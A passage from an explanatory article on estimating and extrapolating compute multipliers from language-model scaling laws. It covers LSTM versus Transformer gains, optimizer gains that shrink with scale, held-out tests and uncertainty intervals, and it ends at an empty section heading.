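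Tuning is a particular worry for the LSTM. Other work supports the Transformer's exponent. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, got values between 0.092 and 0.106 with the same tokenizer and similar text. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that better settings might narrow the gap or change the exponent. For example, published LSTM recipes used dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Turning it off lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. With an exponent of 0.067, that drop is equivalent to using about eight times as much compute, which is as large as the whole gap between the two designs at the higher loss.

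The first version of the paper estimated a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure. The contributions from the better split and the scale-independent improvements haven't changed, so the whole difference comes from the step from LSTMs to early Transformers, whose contribution fell from 725 to 352. The largest LSTM had 11.2 million parameters in the first version and has 20.5 million in the current one.

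The gaps at the two measured losses rose between versions, from 6.3 to 7.9 and from 26 to 29. But the ratio between the two gaps fell from 4.1 to 3.7, so the multiplier grows more slowly in the later version. If the line is anchored at 10¹⁶ FLOP, raising the LSTM's exponent by 0.002 roughly halves the extrapolated gain.

### Whose compute is fixed

According to Gundlach and colleagues' published coefficients, a Transformer would need about 365 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but an LSTM would need about 3,600 times more compute to match a Transformer trained with that same amount.

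Both figures follow from the same two curves. Solving the equation at the start for the reference recipe's compute instead of the candidate's gives:

M = (A_ref / A_cand)^(1/α_ref) × C_cand^(α_cand/α_ref − 1)

At the same number of FLOP, this equals the earlier formula raised to the power α_cand/α_ref:

M (candidate's compute fixed) = M (reference's compute fixed)^(α_cand/α_ref)

Here the power is 0.093/0.067, or 1.39, and 365 raised to it is about 3,600. The two readings are far apart because they compare the designs at different losses. A Transformer with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP reaches a much lower loss than an LSTM with the same compute, and the LSTM falls further behind as the loss falls. Moving along the curves gives the values at smaller scales:

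| Fixed compute (FLOP) | Multiplier if the LSTM has this compute | Multiplier if the Transformer has it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 14 | 37 |
| 10¹⁹ | 49 | 220 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 365 | 3,600 |

Gundlach and colleagues define the multiplier at the reference recipe's compute, as in the middle column, but their total of 3,360 is much closer to the last column's value. The total need not match exactly, because it includes further adjustments, such as one for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. But their sensitivity test also fits only the last column. With the LSTM's compute fixed instead, the same anchored changes in its exponent would give a range of about 140 to 980.

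The choice also changes how far the LSTM's curve is extrapolated. At 40 tokens per parameter, the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Fixing the LSTM's compute at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP extends its curve about five orders of magnitude beyond that run. Fixing the Transformer's compute at the same value instead extends the LSTM's curve to about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly nine orders of magnitude beyond the run. Anyone who reports a large multiplier that changes with scale should therefore give both recipes' compute.

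### Kaplan's and Chinchilla's allocations

A gain can also change with scale without following a single power of compute. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended splitting training compute, C, so that model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. The Chinchilla researchers concluded in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate.

To estimate what the change was worth, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla law gives the true loss for any model size and amount of text. They calculated the loss that a developer following Kaplan's rule would get with compute C, then the compute that the best split would need to reach the same loss. The ratio is:

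M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

The two terms in brackets are the losses due to limited model size and limited text. They shrink at different rates under Kaplan's rule, so the multiplier has no constant slope on logarithmic axes:

| Compute under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Multiplier for the better split |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.07 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.01 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
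| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |

The multiplier is close to 1 between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP because the two rules give nearly the same split between parameters and tokens in that range. At 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. The constants that Gundlach and colleagues use for the Chinchilla law give about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens.

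A researcher who measured this gain only between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP would see it shrink and might conclude that it disappears in large models. Measurements at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP would correctly show it growing, but a power law through those two points predicts 4.2 at 10²³ FLOP instead of 7.3. The curve approaches a true power law, with M growing as C^0.508, only at about 10²³ FLOP and above. It is unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule closely, so the table shows the loss from following the rule closely, which may differ from what the field gained by dropping it.

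Kaplan's rule was itself an extrapolation from small runs that went wrong. Porian and colleagues reproduced it on two collections of web text and traced the disagreement with Chinchilla to three causes:

- **The cost of the last layer.** Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute used by the layer that turns the model's internal numbers into token predictions. This layer takes up a larger share of a small model's compute.
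- **The length of the warmup.** Training begins with a warmup phase, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. A warmup of fixed length takes up much more of a short run than of a long one.
- **The optimizer settings.** The best settings change with scale, so settings that suit one size handicap another.

Correcting all three errors brought the results into excellent agreement with the Chinchilla law. The Chinchilla researchers had suspected that the learning rate decay schedule caused the disagreement, but Porian and colleagues found that careful decay wasn't essential. Each error varies with model size, so it changes the slope of the fitted line.

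### Optimizers whose gains shrink

The clearest reports of shrinking gains concern optimizers. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP treat a whole matrix of parameters together, rather than adjusting each parameter separately as AdamW does. Their developers often report training models 1.4 to 2 times faster than with AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, they tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time until no change helped noticeably. For the largest models, they predicted the best settings from those of the smaller models. A full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters lowered the loss by at most 0.003 compared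 with the predicted settings.

The advantage of the matrix-based optimizers fell from as much as 1.4 times for the smallest models to about 1.1 times for the largest. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's average benchmark score was no better than AdamW's. Many of the larger gains in earlier papers came from weak baselines. For a 100-million-parameter model, correcting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training about twice as fast.

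These figures count tokens instead of FLOP. The two measures nearly agree because both optimizers train a model of the same size, but matrix-based optimizers do some extra computation at every step. Wen and colleagues say good software can keep this overhead below 10%. An overhead of that size could cancel most of a gain of 1.1, though it hardly matters for a gain of 1.4.

They also fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. A simpler calculation suggests how uncertain the point is at which the multiplier reaches 1. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, going from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters takes about 85 times as much compute. If the multiplier falls from 1.4 to 1.1 over that range as a power of compute, it reaches 1 after compute grows by a further factor of about 6. But 1.1 is rounded, and that factor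 would be only about 2 if the true value were 1.05, and more than 20 if it were 1.15.

The gains from the matrix-based optimizers fell with model size but rose with the amount of training text, so two runs with the same compute can have different multipliers. A trend measured across one series of model sizes therefore doesn't apply to every way of adding compute.

### Later work on optimizers

Researchers have since disagreed about whether the trend is real or comes from tuning. Qiu and colleagues found a gain of about 1.4 for Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer, and it held steady from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used theoretical rules to adjust the learning rate to the network's shape, and they made weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero at every step, inversely proportional to the network's width. When they scaled these settings incorrectly, the gains vanished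 quickly as the models grew, much as they would if the exponents truly differed.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the researchers who had reported the shrinkage, also points to weight decay. They replaced weight decay for most of the network's matrices with a rule that keeps each matrix, and each update to it, at a constant size. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was again only about 10% faster than AdamW, but the modified version was 20–30% faster, and its lead grew with longer training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. That comparison doesn't directly test the predicted reversal at 7 billion, because it uses a different version of Muon and the researchers chose both runs' settings by hand.

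Tuning can even reverse a trend. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a version of Muon that changes the strength of weight decay during training. When this version and the baseline used the same standard product of learning rate and weight decay, the new version's advantage was large but shrank with scale. After each was tuned separately, it was about a tenth as large and grew with scale. The standard product was too high for both methods but hurt the baseline more, and it came closer to the best value as models grew. But the upward trend rests on three model sizes, the largest with only 15 million active parameters, and some of the best settings lay outside the search range.

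*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports a similar reversal from changing one setting of its optimizer, ADANA. The gain over AdamW shrank at larger scales when the setting was 0.75, as Muon's did, but grew when it was 0.85.

Fitting a separate curve to each optimizer doesn't settle the matter. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, did more than 250 training runs with models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted the Chinchilla form to five optimizers. Two of their fits show the problem:

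| Optimizer | Exponent for model size | Exponent for tokens | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.11 |
| Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.90 |

The fitted constants don't reliably show whether Muon's advantage over AdamW shrinks with scale, because a change in one constant can be offset by changes in others. AdamW's larger exponents suggest that the advantage shrinks, but Muon's loss floor is 0.21 lower, which suggests that AdamW could never catch up at a large enough scale. When Volkova and colleagues left out one run at a time, the coefficient for model size in AdamW's law, 4,966, had a standard deviation of 4,612.

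They propose giving every optimizer AdamW's exponents and floor. Each new optimizer then has only two constants of its own, ρ_N and ρ_D, which measure how much larger the model and its training text effectively become. This makes the fits much more stable, but it also assumes that the compute multiplier doesn't change with scale. An optimizer that acts as though it had ρ_N times the parameters and ρ_D times the tokens acts as though it had ρ_N × ρ_D times the compute, so that product is the multiplier at every scale when each recipe uses its best split of compute between parameters and tokens.

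Even so, the gain in tokens at a fixed model size can shrink. Suppose ρ_N is 1.2 and ρ_D is 1.15, so the compute multiplier is always 1.38. With the fitted AdamW constants and 20 tokens per parameter, AdamW would need 1.85 times as many tokens to match the new optimizer on a 130-million-parameter model, but 1.66 times as many on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Part of the reported shrinkage could therefore come from holding model size fixed.

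*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found almost the same scaling exponent for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon, so the multipliers over AdamW are nearly constant as compute grows. At a loss within the fitted range, they were 1.55 for Muon and 2.01 for the modified Muon, with intervals of about 5% either way. The fits assume an irreducible loss of zero, which has little effect on the multipliers at that loss but would affect a long extrapolation.

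Theory doesn't yet explain the shrinkage either. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a simple network in which only the last layer learns, using simplified stand-ins for Muon and AdamW. On data resembling natural language, the loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.31 for Muon's stand-in and 0.16 for AdamW's. This would make Muon's advantage grow rapidly with model size. But every layer learns in a real language model, and Ramani and Jain say their simple network can't explain why the measured gains sometimes shrink.

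*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes that developers have trained several very large models with Muon, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. This makes a general reversal at 7 billion parameters less likely, but calculating a multiplier would require an equally well-tuned AdamW run at a similar scale.

### Do small-scale gains survive?

Some critics of long extrapolations think most gains measured on small models shrink as compute grows. An improvement may help with one capability that larger models acquire anyway, or depend on a kind of data that runs out. Other gains may appear only because loss was measured before the end of training, while the learning rate was still high. Wen and colleagues saw optimizers' loss curves cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate fell. These critics think only a few broad changes keep their value over many orders of magnitude of compute,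 and that multiplying many small gains greatly overstates progress.

The way researchers select ideas is another reason to expect multipliers to shrink with compute. Researchers usually develop and tune an idea on small models, and keep it if it wins there. This favors ideas that are best suited to small models, along with some that won by luck. The average multiplier of the selected ideas should therefore fall at larger scales, even if the multipliers of ideas in general don't tend to shrink.

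Gundlach and colleagues point out that small tests can also miss valuable ideas. In the first version of their paper, the Transformer was only about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but its extrapolated gain exceeded 100 at 10²³. An idea could even be harmful at small scale and useful at large scale. For example, a laboratory that kept only changes that improved its small models would reject a candidate whose multiplier is 0.8 at 10¹⁹ FLOP. But if the candidate's exponent is 10% larger than the reference recipe's, it breaks even at about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and has a multiplier of 2.8 at 10²⁵.

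The two views are compatible because one concerns ideas that pass small tests and the other concerns ideas that fail them. The evidence for fading is stronger in one respect, because researchers have seen optimizer gains shrink between models they trained, even if poor tuning explains part of the decline. For the Transformer, the training runs support a growing advantage over the LSTM at small scales, but the estimate of that advantage at 10²² FLOP comes almost entirely from the fitted exponents.

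## Testing an extrapolation against larger runs

A researcher can test an extrapolation method by leaving out the largest runs, fitting the curve to the others, and seeing how well it predicts the held-out runs. This shows whether the method would have worked at a smaller scale than the one of interest, but the curve itself can't be checked at a scale where nobody has trained a model.

### How to run the test

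1. Sort the runs by compute and leave out the largest budgets. Runs with the same budget should stay together, because any that remained in the fit would give away the answer for the rest.
2. Fit the curve to the remaining runs, estimating everything again, including the loss floor. A floor taken from the full set already contains information about the held-out runs.
3. Predict the loss of each held-out run and record the error with its sign.
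4. Find the compute at which the fitted curve reaches the run's measured loss, and divide it by the compute the run actually used. This gives the error in compute.
5. Move the cut and repeat, so that the predictions cover several distances.

Bryant and Liu describe a systematic version of this test for large sets of runs. They first fit the smallest 40% of runs and predict the rest in slices of 10%. They then raise the cutoff by five percentage points and repeat, stopping when it passes 85%.

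A small ladder gives far fewer predictions, but even these can be enough to detect a bad curve. Suppose the invented recipe from earlier, with a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.15, is run without noise at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a researcher wrongly fits a pure power law, which has no floor.

| Largest budget in the fit (FLOP) | Held-out budget (FLOP) | Error in loss | Estimated compute ÷ actual compute |
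|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.16 × 10¹⁸ | −1.2% | 0.84 |
| 3.16 × 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | −1.8% | 0.77 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | −3.0% | 0.65 |

Here, a 3% error in loss means underestimating the compute by a third, even though the fit may look excellent on a plot. The predictions are all too low and get worse with distance. Noise would push some up and others down, so this pattern suggests that the formula has the wrong shape. The held-out test reveals this problem, but the 95% interval from an earlier section did not. When the same power law was fitted to all five runs there, its interval for the compute needed to reach a loss of 2.2 ended at less than half the true value.

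The test covers at most one order of magnitude of compute here, and the loss of 2.2 is 1.7 orders beyond the largest run. If a curve fails the test over a short distance, that is a good reason to reject it for a longer one, but passing doesn't show that it will hold further out. Testing over a longer distance also requires holding out more budgets from the fit. If only three remain, a power law with a free floor can pass through all of them exactly, which leaves no fitting errors that could reveal a problem.

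Trying several formulas and keeping the one with the smallest held-out error makes that error an underestimate of the error on new models. Lourie and colleagues avoid this by fitting their laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, validating on models with 67 and 134 million, and saving models with 268 million for the final test. If training text grows in proportion to model size, the test models use about 60 times as much compute as the largest models in the fit.

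Their results also show why one held-out size isn't enough. Forcing the exponents for model size and data to be equal slightly improved the predictions at 268 million parameters but made them worse at the validation sizes. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of training had a much clearer benefit. It cut the mean squared error on the test models by 98%, which makes a typical error about seven times smaller.

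The held-out runs need good tuning too. If a large run has poor settings, its loss will be too high, and a correct curve's prediction will seem too low. Lourie and colleagues therefore compared every fit, including those based on very little tuning, with the best results from their full search.

### Errors on published training runs

Bryant and Liu tested extrapolation on five published sets of language-model runs. For each set, they fitted several formulas to about 90% of the runs and predicted the loss of the 10% with the most compute. The table shows the typical error in loss, using the median over 200 refits to resampled data.

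| Published runs | Chinchilla form | Broken power law | Farseer form | Saturating form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2.3% | 6.7% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Runs that repeat their training text | 9.3% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| Runs with far more text than usual for their size | 3.7% | 12.7% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Porian and colleagues' runs | 9.8% | 12.2% | 8.4% | 6.3% |
| Farseer | 2.2% | 10.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

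Farseer refers to both a set of about 400 runs and a nine-parameter formula whose exponents depend on model size. The saturating form is Bryant and Liu's own. The broken power law performs poorly, partly because it describes each run with a single number, while the other three formulas treat model size and data separately.

How much an error in loss changes the compute estimate depends on the slope of the curve. With the earlier example's loss of 2.2, floor of 1.7 and exponent of 0.154, an error of 0.5% in loss changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.15, and an error of 2.3% changes it by about 1.9. An error of 6.3% changes it by a factor of 5 to 8, depending on the direction. The saturating form had the lowest error on all five sets, but on two of them its error would still be too large to estimate a compute multiplier of 2.

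The choice of held-out runs affects which formula looks best. When Bryant and Liu held out random runs from the Chinchilla set, two other formulas, including Farseer's, predicted them better than the saturating form did. Runs chosen at random mostly fall between smaller and larger runs in the fit, so predicting them is close to interpolation. When they held out the largest runs instead, the same two formulas had about twice the saturating form's error.

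A formula that has predicted other people's runs well may still predict new ones poorly. Bryant and Liu also trained small Transformers on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. On the runs with the most compute, the saturating form's typical error was about 20%, compared with 8% for a formula designed for repeated text. Refitting can also change the error a lot. On the runs with unusually large amounts of text, the saturating form's error ranged from 0.5% to 9.1% across the resampled fits.

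Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, ran a test that is closer to how developers use scaling curves. They sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups, each with a fixed number of training tokens per parameter. They held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group, 112 in all, and fitted each formula once to all the remaining runs. Their own formula, the Skaling law, adds one parameter to the Chinchilla form:

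L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla form. With any other value, the benefit of a larger model depends on how much text it is trained on. For comparison, they also fitted a separate power law with a floor to each group.

The last column below converts the errors for runs with 10 to 40 tokens per parameter into compute, using the same example as before.

| Formula | Average error, all 112 runs | Average error, 10 to 40 tokens per parameter | Compute: divide or multiply by |
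|---|---|---|---|
| Skaling | 0.60% | 0.88% | 1.29 |
| Farseer | 0.80% | 1.20% | 1.41 |
| Separate power laws | 0.99% | 0.77% | 1.25 |
| Chinchilla | 2.34% | 3.47% | 2.7 |

Over all the runs, the Skaling law's error is 3.9 times smaller than the Chinchilla form's. The third column matters more for compute multipliers, because a scaling curve should describe runs with a good split between model size and training text. Videau and colleagues call 10 to 40 tokens per parameter the optimal range, and the separate power laws were the most accurate there. A researcher who keeps the ratio fixed and only needs to predict loss from compute may therefore gain nothing from a more elaborate formula. But even the best result in the table corresponds to a compute error of about 25%. An error of that size would hide a 10% compute saving from a better optimizer, unless most of the error cancelled between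 the two recipes being compared.

Videau and colleagues also tested their formula on 134 of their own runs of up to 10²¹ FLOP, and predicted three further runs at about 10²² FLOP. The Chinchilla form had an average error of 0.81% on randomly held-out runs inside the fitted range, but 5.17% on the three large runs. In the example, an error of 5.17% would change the compute estimate by a factor of 4 or 5. The Skaling law's error on the large runs was 0.70%. Its advantage depends on the data, though. On the original Chinchilla runs, it did about as well as the Chinchilla form.

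A held-out error tests the whole fitting method, not just the formula. Bryant and Liu used the Farseer formula to predict the seven largest Farseer runs, and their predictions were close. Videau and colleagues used the same formula to predict the same runs, but their error averaged 2.4% and varied widely between fits. Trying several optimizers, including Farseer's own fitting code, didn't help much. They had also fitted the formula to about 300 runs instead of 400, because they held out other large runs as well.

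A test on larger runs may also provide little information about the floor. In Videau and colleagues' fits, the Chinchilla form had a floor of 0.45 and the Skaling law had a floor of 0.03, yet their errors on the same seven runs were nearly equal, at 2.5% and 2.3%. Bryant and Liu call this test "far extrapolation", but the runs used only 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest run in their fit.

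### Forecasts made before a run

When researchers test an extrapolation on old runs left out of the fit, they already know the results and can adjust the method until it works. They can't do this if they make the forecast before the run finishes. The best-known early example is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss, published in 2023. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and reported that the forecast matched the final loss very accurately.

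Reflection made a similar forecast for Beam. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, the finished base model "matched its predicted performance" on code and web text that Reflection had removed from the training data. The accompanying plot of loss against compute covers four orders of magnitude, but most of that range lies within the ladder, and the extrapolation covers only about 1.2 orders. An error of 1% in loss would be hard to see on such a plot, but in the example above it would change the compute estimate by a third.

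The match also provides little evidence about the compute multipliers of the individual changes that went into Beam. Requiring each change to help across the whole ladder guards against gains that appear at one size by luck. But Reflection estimated those gains from the baseline's curve, and Beam's final loss tests only the curve of the finished recipe. Checking the gains at full scale would require training the old baseline at that size too.

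Reflection used an intermediate check that can reveal overlapping gains. It periodically combined many proposed changes, trained the next-largest model on the ladder with them, and adopted the combination as the new baseline if the result agreed with the projection. For example, ten independent changes with compute multipliers of 1.06 each should give about 1.8 together. If the larger model shows a gain of only 1.4, some of the changes overlap or their gains shrink with scale.

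A held-out test can miss a problem that starts only at the final scale. Beam's training run went through its code data an average of 2.3 times. The smaller models needed much less text, so with the full collection they would have seen too little repetition to show its effects. Reflection therefore gave each smaller model an amount of text proportional to its number of training tokens. Every model then repeated each source about as often as Beam would, so any harm from repetition could show up in the smaller models' results.

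### From one curve to the multiplier

A forecast for a single recipe tests only one of the two curves behind a compute multiplier. Chen and colleagues, for example, fitted one curve to their growing model, Untied-Grow, and one to a standard Transformer, using runs on FineWeb-Edu between about 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. The fitted exponents were 0.1146 for Untied-Grow and 0.1095 for the standard Transformer, with a shared floor estimated from the standard runs. They then trained a larger Untied-Grow model, with 7.4 billion parameters and eight times the compute of the largest run in its fit.

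They had chosen this model's size from a benchmark forecast, aiming to match GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version. For each task, they predicted the loss on the correct answers from compute, then the accuracy from that loss. They forecast an overall score of 0.384, and the model scored 0.387.

The model's loss on FineWeb-Edu was 0.03 below the forecast. Chen and colleagues treat this as confirming the curve, and it suggests that Untied-Grow's improvement continued at least as fast as predicted. But if the reducible loss was about 1, the fitted curve predicts that reaching the measured loss would take about 30% more compute than the model used. That is a substantial error next to an estimated compute multiplier of 1.8.

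Chen and colleagues report three multipliers, but the evidence for some is much stronger than for others. The table shows how much compute a standard Transformer would need if each multiplier were correct, and how far that exceeds the largest standard Transformer run, which used about 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Stated multiplier | Compute of Untied-Grow (FLOP) | Nearest Untied-Grow runs | Compute of the standard Transformer (FLOP) | Distance beyond its runs (orders of magnitude) |
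|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 10²⁰ | Runs used in the fit | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.2 |
| 1.8 | 1.23 × 10²¹ | The check run | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 1.3 |
| 2.7 | 10²⁵ | The check run, 3.9 orders below | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 |

The 1.6 estimate is well supported because it depends mainly on runs both recipes completed. For the 1.8 estimate, the check run supports only Untied-Grow's curve. It adds little support for the 2.7 estimate, which requires that curve to hold over nearly five orders of magnitude. The check run tested less than one of them, and it did not test the standard Transformer's extrapolation at all.

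Measuring the standard Transformer's loss at the same scale could considerably change the estimated compute multiplier of 1.8, which comes from the two fitted curves and not from the check run's measured loss. Suppose again that the reducible loss is about 1. If the standard Transformer's curve is exactly right, the check run's better-than-expected loss raises the multiplier to about 2.4. But both curves may predict too high a loss for a shared reason, such as a floor that is too high. If the standard Transformer would also do 0.03 better than its forecast, the multiplier stays at about 1.8, and if it would do 0.06 better, the multiplier falls to about 1.4. The check run's result is equally consistent with all three cases.

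The benchmark results show the same problem. Using benchmark scores instead of loss, Chen and colleagues estimate that the standard Transformer would need 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as Untied-Grow to match GPT-3 models of different sizes. The check run came close to Untied-Grow's forecasts for both loss and benchmark score, but the two measures give clearly different compute multipliers at about the same scale.

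Researchers can test a multiplier directly, without training more models, if their existing runs for both recipes cover a wide enough range of compute. Chen and colleagues, for example, could leave out both recipes' runs above 10¹⁹ FLOP on their main dataset, extend the two curves, and compare the predicted multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP with the 1.55 they found by interpolation. This also tests how much the two curves' errors cancel, since cancellation can produce a good multiplier from mediocre predictions. If the errors point in opposite directions, the multiplier can be poor even when each curve looks fairly accurate.

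Testing the reference curve further out requires a larger reference run, but that run doesn't have to match the candidate's best loss. A standard Transformer trained with 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP would test its curve at eight times its largest existing budget, the same ratio as in the Untied-Grow check. It would use about two-thirds as much compute as that check and a little over a third of the 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP that a full match is estimated to need. If its loss were also about 0.03 below the forecast, the estimate of 1.8 would be much easier to believe.

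## Setting an interval and reporting the result

An interval for an extrapolated multiplier should contain the value that direct training would give. No standard method accounts for every source of error, so readers need to know which errors an interval includes as well as how wide it is.

### Propagating the fit's covariance

Most curve-fitting software returns a covariance matrix along with the fitted constants. The matrix estimates how far off each constant could be and how the errors are correlated. For example, when the fitted floor is too high, the fitted exponent tends to be too large.

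Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, used this matrix to compare two kinds of model that learn from captioned images. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and MaMMUT also learns to write the captions. They trained both at many sizes and fitted a curve to the error rate on ImageNet. The curve is a power law with a floor, plus a constant that levels it off at very small scales. They calculated 95% intervals as follows:

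1. Fit the constants and take their covariance matrix, Σ.
2. Calculate how much the prediction at the new amount of compute changes when each constant changes slightly. These derivatives form a vector, J.
3. Calculate the variance of the prediction, σ² = Jᵀ Σ J.
4. Extend the interval t × σ either side of the prediction, where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the number of points minus the number of fitted constants.

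At 2.14 × 10²¹ FLOP, their curves predict an accuracy of 79.6% for CLIP (78.8% to 80.4%) and 81.6% for MaMMUT (81.1% to 82.1%). Small errors in accuracy correspond to large errors in compute. According to the fitted curves, CLIP would need nearly three times as much compute to match MaMMUT's 81.6%, and an error of 0.8 percentage points in CLIP's curve would change that multiplier by a factor of about 1.6. It is therefore better to apply the four steps to the logarithm of the multiplier, using the constants of both curves. If the recipes share a floor, both curves should be fitted together so that Σ includes the shared error.

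The formula for σ² covers uncertainty in the curve's position, but a single new run also varies around the curve. One held-out MaMMUT model scored 78.4%, just outside its interval of 77.1% to 78.3%. Adding the variance of the fitting errors to σ² widens the interval to allow for this variation.

The method also assumes that the formula is right and that the larger run follows the same recipe as the smaller ones. For models that saw 12.8 billion image samples, the curves predicted 79.6% for CLIP and 82.0% for MaMMUT, a gap of 2.4 points. The actual scores were 79.2% and 80.3%, a gap of 1.1 points. MaMMUT's score was well below the bottom of its interval, 81.5%. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the shortfall to repeated data, because the training set had only 1.4 billion images and the runs used to fit the curves had repeated them much less.

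### Resampling the runs

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by creating many artificial versions of the data, repeating the whole calculation on each, and measuring how much the answers vary. It is useful when a multiplier comes from a procedure with no simple error formula, such as Patel and Han's rule of taking the leftmost point where a curve reaches the reference score.

Patel and Han used a parametric bootstrap of their entire procedure. They estimated the noise at each point from runs with different seeds. Then they repeatedly drew artificial scores with that much noise, rebuilt the curves, and read off the multiplier.

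The reported error bars extend one standard deviation each way, so they should contain the true value only about two-thirds of the time, even if noise is the only source of error. The reported gain from model improvements is 1.24 times per year, with a range of 1.19 to 1.29. Over six years, that range compounds to 2.8 to 4.6, around a total gain of 3.7 times. If the range also extends one standard deviation each way, a 95% interval for the total would run from about 2.3 to 5.9.

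Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty in their model multipliers to be larger than the error bars show, because they did only limited tuning. A bootstrap can't detect poor tuning, since every artificial dataset is built from the same poorly tuned runs. They also warn that extrapolation adds error to the multipliers for NeoX and the Pile.

With only one run at each size, a researcher can resample the fitting errors instead. *M3* (2026), which describes a model of financial market activity, does this for a Chinchilla-type law fitted to 20 runs. The 95% interval for the model-size exponent is 0.26 to 0.51, although a fit to the smaller models predicted the losses of the largest to within about 1%. A curve can therefore predict well over a short extrapolation even when its slope is too uncertain for a long one. According to the paper, the intervals depend on the chosen runs and formula and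 don't capture variation between repeated runs.

Another common method is to refit the curve to random subsets of the runs. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) does this 100 times, each time drawing 90% of its data without replacement, and treats the narrow intervals as evidence of a robust fit. But any two subsets share most of their runs, so the refits agree more closely than fits to independent experiments would. If each subset contains a fraction f of n independent runs, the spread of the refits is about √((1 − f)/f) times the true standard error. The intervals therefore need to be about three times as wide for 90% subsets and twice as wide for 80% subsets. Drawing n runs with replacement avoids this problem.

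### The Chinchilla intervals

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Chinchilla law, contains the best-known mistake with such intervals. It used three methods to estimate the exponent *a*, which determines how quickly model size should grow with compute. Its intervals run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the estimates from refits to samples of 80% of the data.

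| Method | Estimate of a | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss along training curves | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
| Best model size at each budget | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
| Formula fitted to all losses | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |

Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the third method on 240 runs that they reconstructed from a plot. They found a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval 0.046 wide, or 46 times the published width of 0.001. They round this ratio to 50, and 240 × 50² gives the 600,000 runs mentioned earlier. Without rounding, the result would be about 510,000. The earlier factor of 35 is lower because it allows for the original researchers having had up to 500 runs.

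Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, recovered the data from the same plot with their own software and found an interval about 0.045 wide.

This happened because the Chinchilla researchers had averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of adding it up, which made their optimizer stop too early. Each bootstrap refit therefore ended close to where it had started, and the refits looked almost identical.

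The published table already had a warning sign, since the first and third intervals don't overlap even though both are for the same exponent. The estimates from the three methods differ by up to 0.04, which is 40 times the width of the third interval. To catch this kind of error, a researcher can start some of the refits from very different constants and check that they end at the same answer. The researcher can also compare the bootstrap's spread with the spread given by the covariance formula, since a large disagreement usually means one of them is wrong.

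### Trying other formulas and floors

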